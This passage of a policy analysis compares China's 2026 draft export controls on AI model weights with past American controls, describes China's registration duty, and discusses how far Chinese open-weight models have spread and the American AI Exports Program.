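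Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that developers that want to publish weights in future would get an automatic licence. This is much milder than the limits on foreigners' downloads of weights that officials considered in July, when the ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. People in the industry had warned regulators about tighter controls (TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*), and the regulators seem to have listened.

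Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants to use ERNIE 5.0. Its position under the draft would depend on how it gets the model, going by the ministry's answers in Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*:

- If the bank sends prompts to Baidu through an API, Baidu needs no licence.
- If Baidu installs the model on its own cloud servers in Indonesia, it can get an automatic licence.
- If Baidu installs the model on the bank's servers, it has to apply for an ordinary licence.

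Beijing would therefore place its strictest controls on the arrangement that gives the bank the most independence, which makes sense for a government that wants to keep its technology.

### The American and Chinese thresholds

China proposed a control on AI model weights a month before the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed its own, category 4E091, which it had never enforced. Both controls use the same threshold for training compute.

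| | American control, January 2025 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Other ways to be covered | None | 2 trillion parameters, or a top-ten ranking |
| Weights already published | Exempt | Exempt |
| Publishing new weights | Exempt | Automatic licence |
| Closed model no better than a published one | Exempt | No general exemption |
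| Destination | Open to 18 partners, presumption of denial elsewhere | No country groups, but easier terms for members of a Chinese-backed AI organisation |
| API access | Not covered | Not covered |

Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, contrasted the draft with American rules that sort countries into groups. The contrast is only partly fair. A country's relations with Beijing would still matter, because the draft promises "more convenience" for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

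The American control also reached further than the Chinese draft, which concerns transfers from China to other countries. It covered weights trained on American chips anywhere in the world, according to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025). China took the same view of API access that BIS had held before June 2026.

An automatic licence gives developers less security than an exemption, because officials could start to examine or delay applications without rewriting the thresholds. Beijing could use this to slow the release of Chinese model weights. For now it has little reason to do so, because Chinese developers gain users abroad by offering free downloads.

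### Registration

The draft's restrictions were not yet in force in early December. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November, and no final version had appeared by then or in the weeks that followed. But Announcement No. 48 also created a duty that took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the Ministry of Commerce before it exports any of the 40 technologies. The duty applies if the company:

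- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses it for use abroad;
- comes under the ownership or control of a foreigner;
- receives a notice from the ministry that it must register.

The third case would cover another sale like that of Manus. The fourth resembles an American is-informed letter, but requires only registration. The company must report the recipient, the destination, the technology's use and the expected price. The duty also covers exports that were under way on 16 October.

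DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licences, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cited Yuyuan Tantian. Both companies finished registering within a week, which is a good sign for other developers. However, these are well-known companies and smaller ones may wait longer, and the news came from state-affiliated media eager to deny that China was closing its doors.

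### Whether users switched to Chinese models

Critics argue that American restrictions drive foreigners to Chinese models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how many Chinese developers first built on Llama, an American model whose weights Meta had published. By 2025, American developers had begun to depend on Chinese models.

OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, worked with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to study a year of OpenRouter's traffic up to November 2025. Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2 percent of weekly traffic in late 2024 and almost 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, averaging about 13 percent. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that Chinese models made up about 17 percent of downloads over a similar period, slightly more than American ones.

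Neither figure measures the whole market. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, and one person can download a model many times or download it and never use it. But both figures show that Chinese models were spreading before Washington restricted any American ones, so the June order cannot have started the trend. Price and open weights explain it better. According to the House report of November 2026, American companies also adopted Chinese models widely, although no American rule threatened them because of their nationality.

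The order may have sped up the trend, but its effect is hard to isolate. Because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, researchers cannot compare foreigners who lost access with Americans who kept it. Moonshot also released Kimi K3 in July, so a rise in the use of Chinese models that summer could reflect a better product. Customers who lost Fable 5 could most easily switch to another American model, since OpenAI's and Google's existing models stayed on sale.

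Customers who care most about continuity, such as hospitals and power companies, are more likely to make a lasting shift. The relevant advantage for them is having the weights. A Chinese API would leave them exposed to Beijing just as Fable 5 left them exposed to Washington, while a downloaded model from Mistral would protect them just as well as one from Alibaba. They would still have to accept weaker performance and test for the hidden biases and security flaws that worry American officials.

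### The American AI exports programme

The Trump administration restricts some exports but also wants foreigners to buy more American AI. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose packages to sell abroad. Each package must include computing hardware, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for a field such as health care or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

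The programme offers a country such as Kenya computers to run a model and people who can adapt it. Free Chinese weights come with neither and are of little use without them. Subsidised finance could also offset part of the Chinese price advantage. The Commerce Department began by asking industry for comments in October 2025, and Transport Topics reported in 2026 that its drive to export AI chips had stalled.

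Buying one of these packages would also tie the buyer's hospitals or farms to American suppliers for years. The president's order requires the packages to comply with export controls, so the US government could use a letter like the one Anthropic received to cut off the model at the centre of a system it had helped to sell. A loan would not reduce that risk, but the government could do so by promising notice before any suspension or by including models whose weights the customer can keep.

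The new licence requirement in the November 2026 chip rule covers Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, the kind of growing markets the programme would need, but exempts American companies. The easiest way for a government there to get American AI is therefore to let an American company own the computers, which is the dependence that sovereign AI programmes are meant to avoid.
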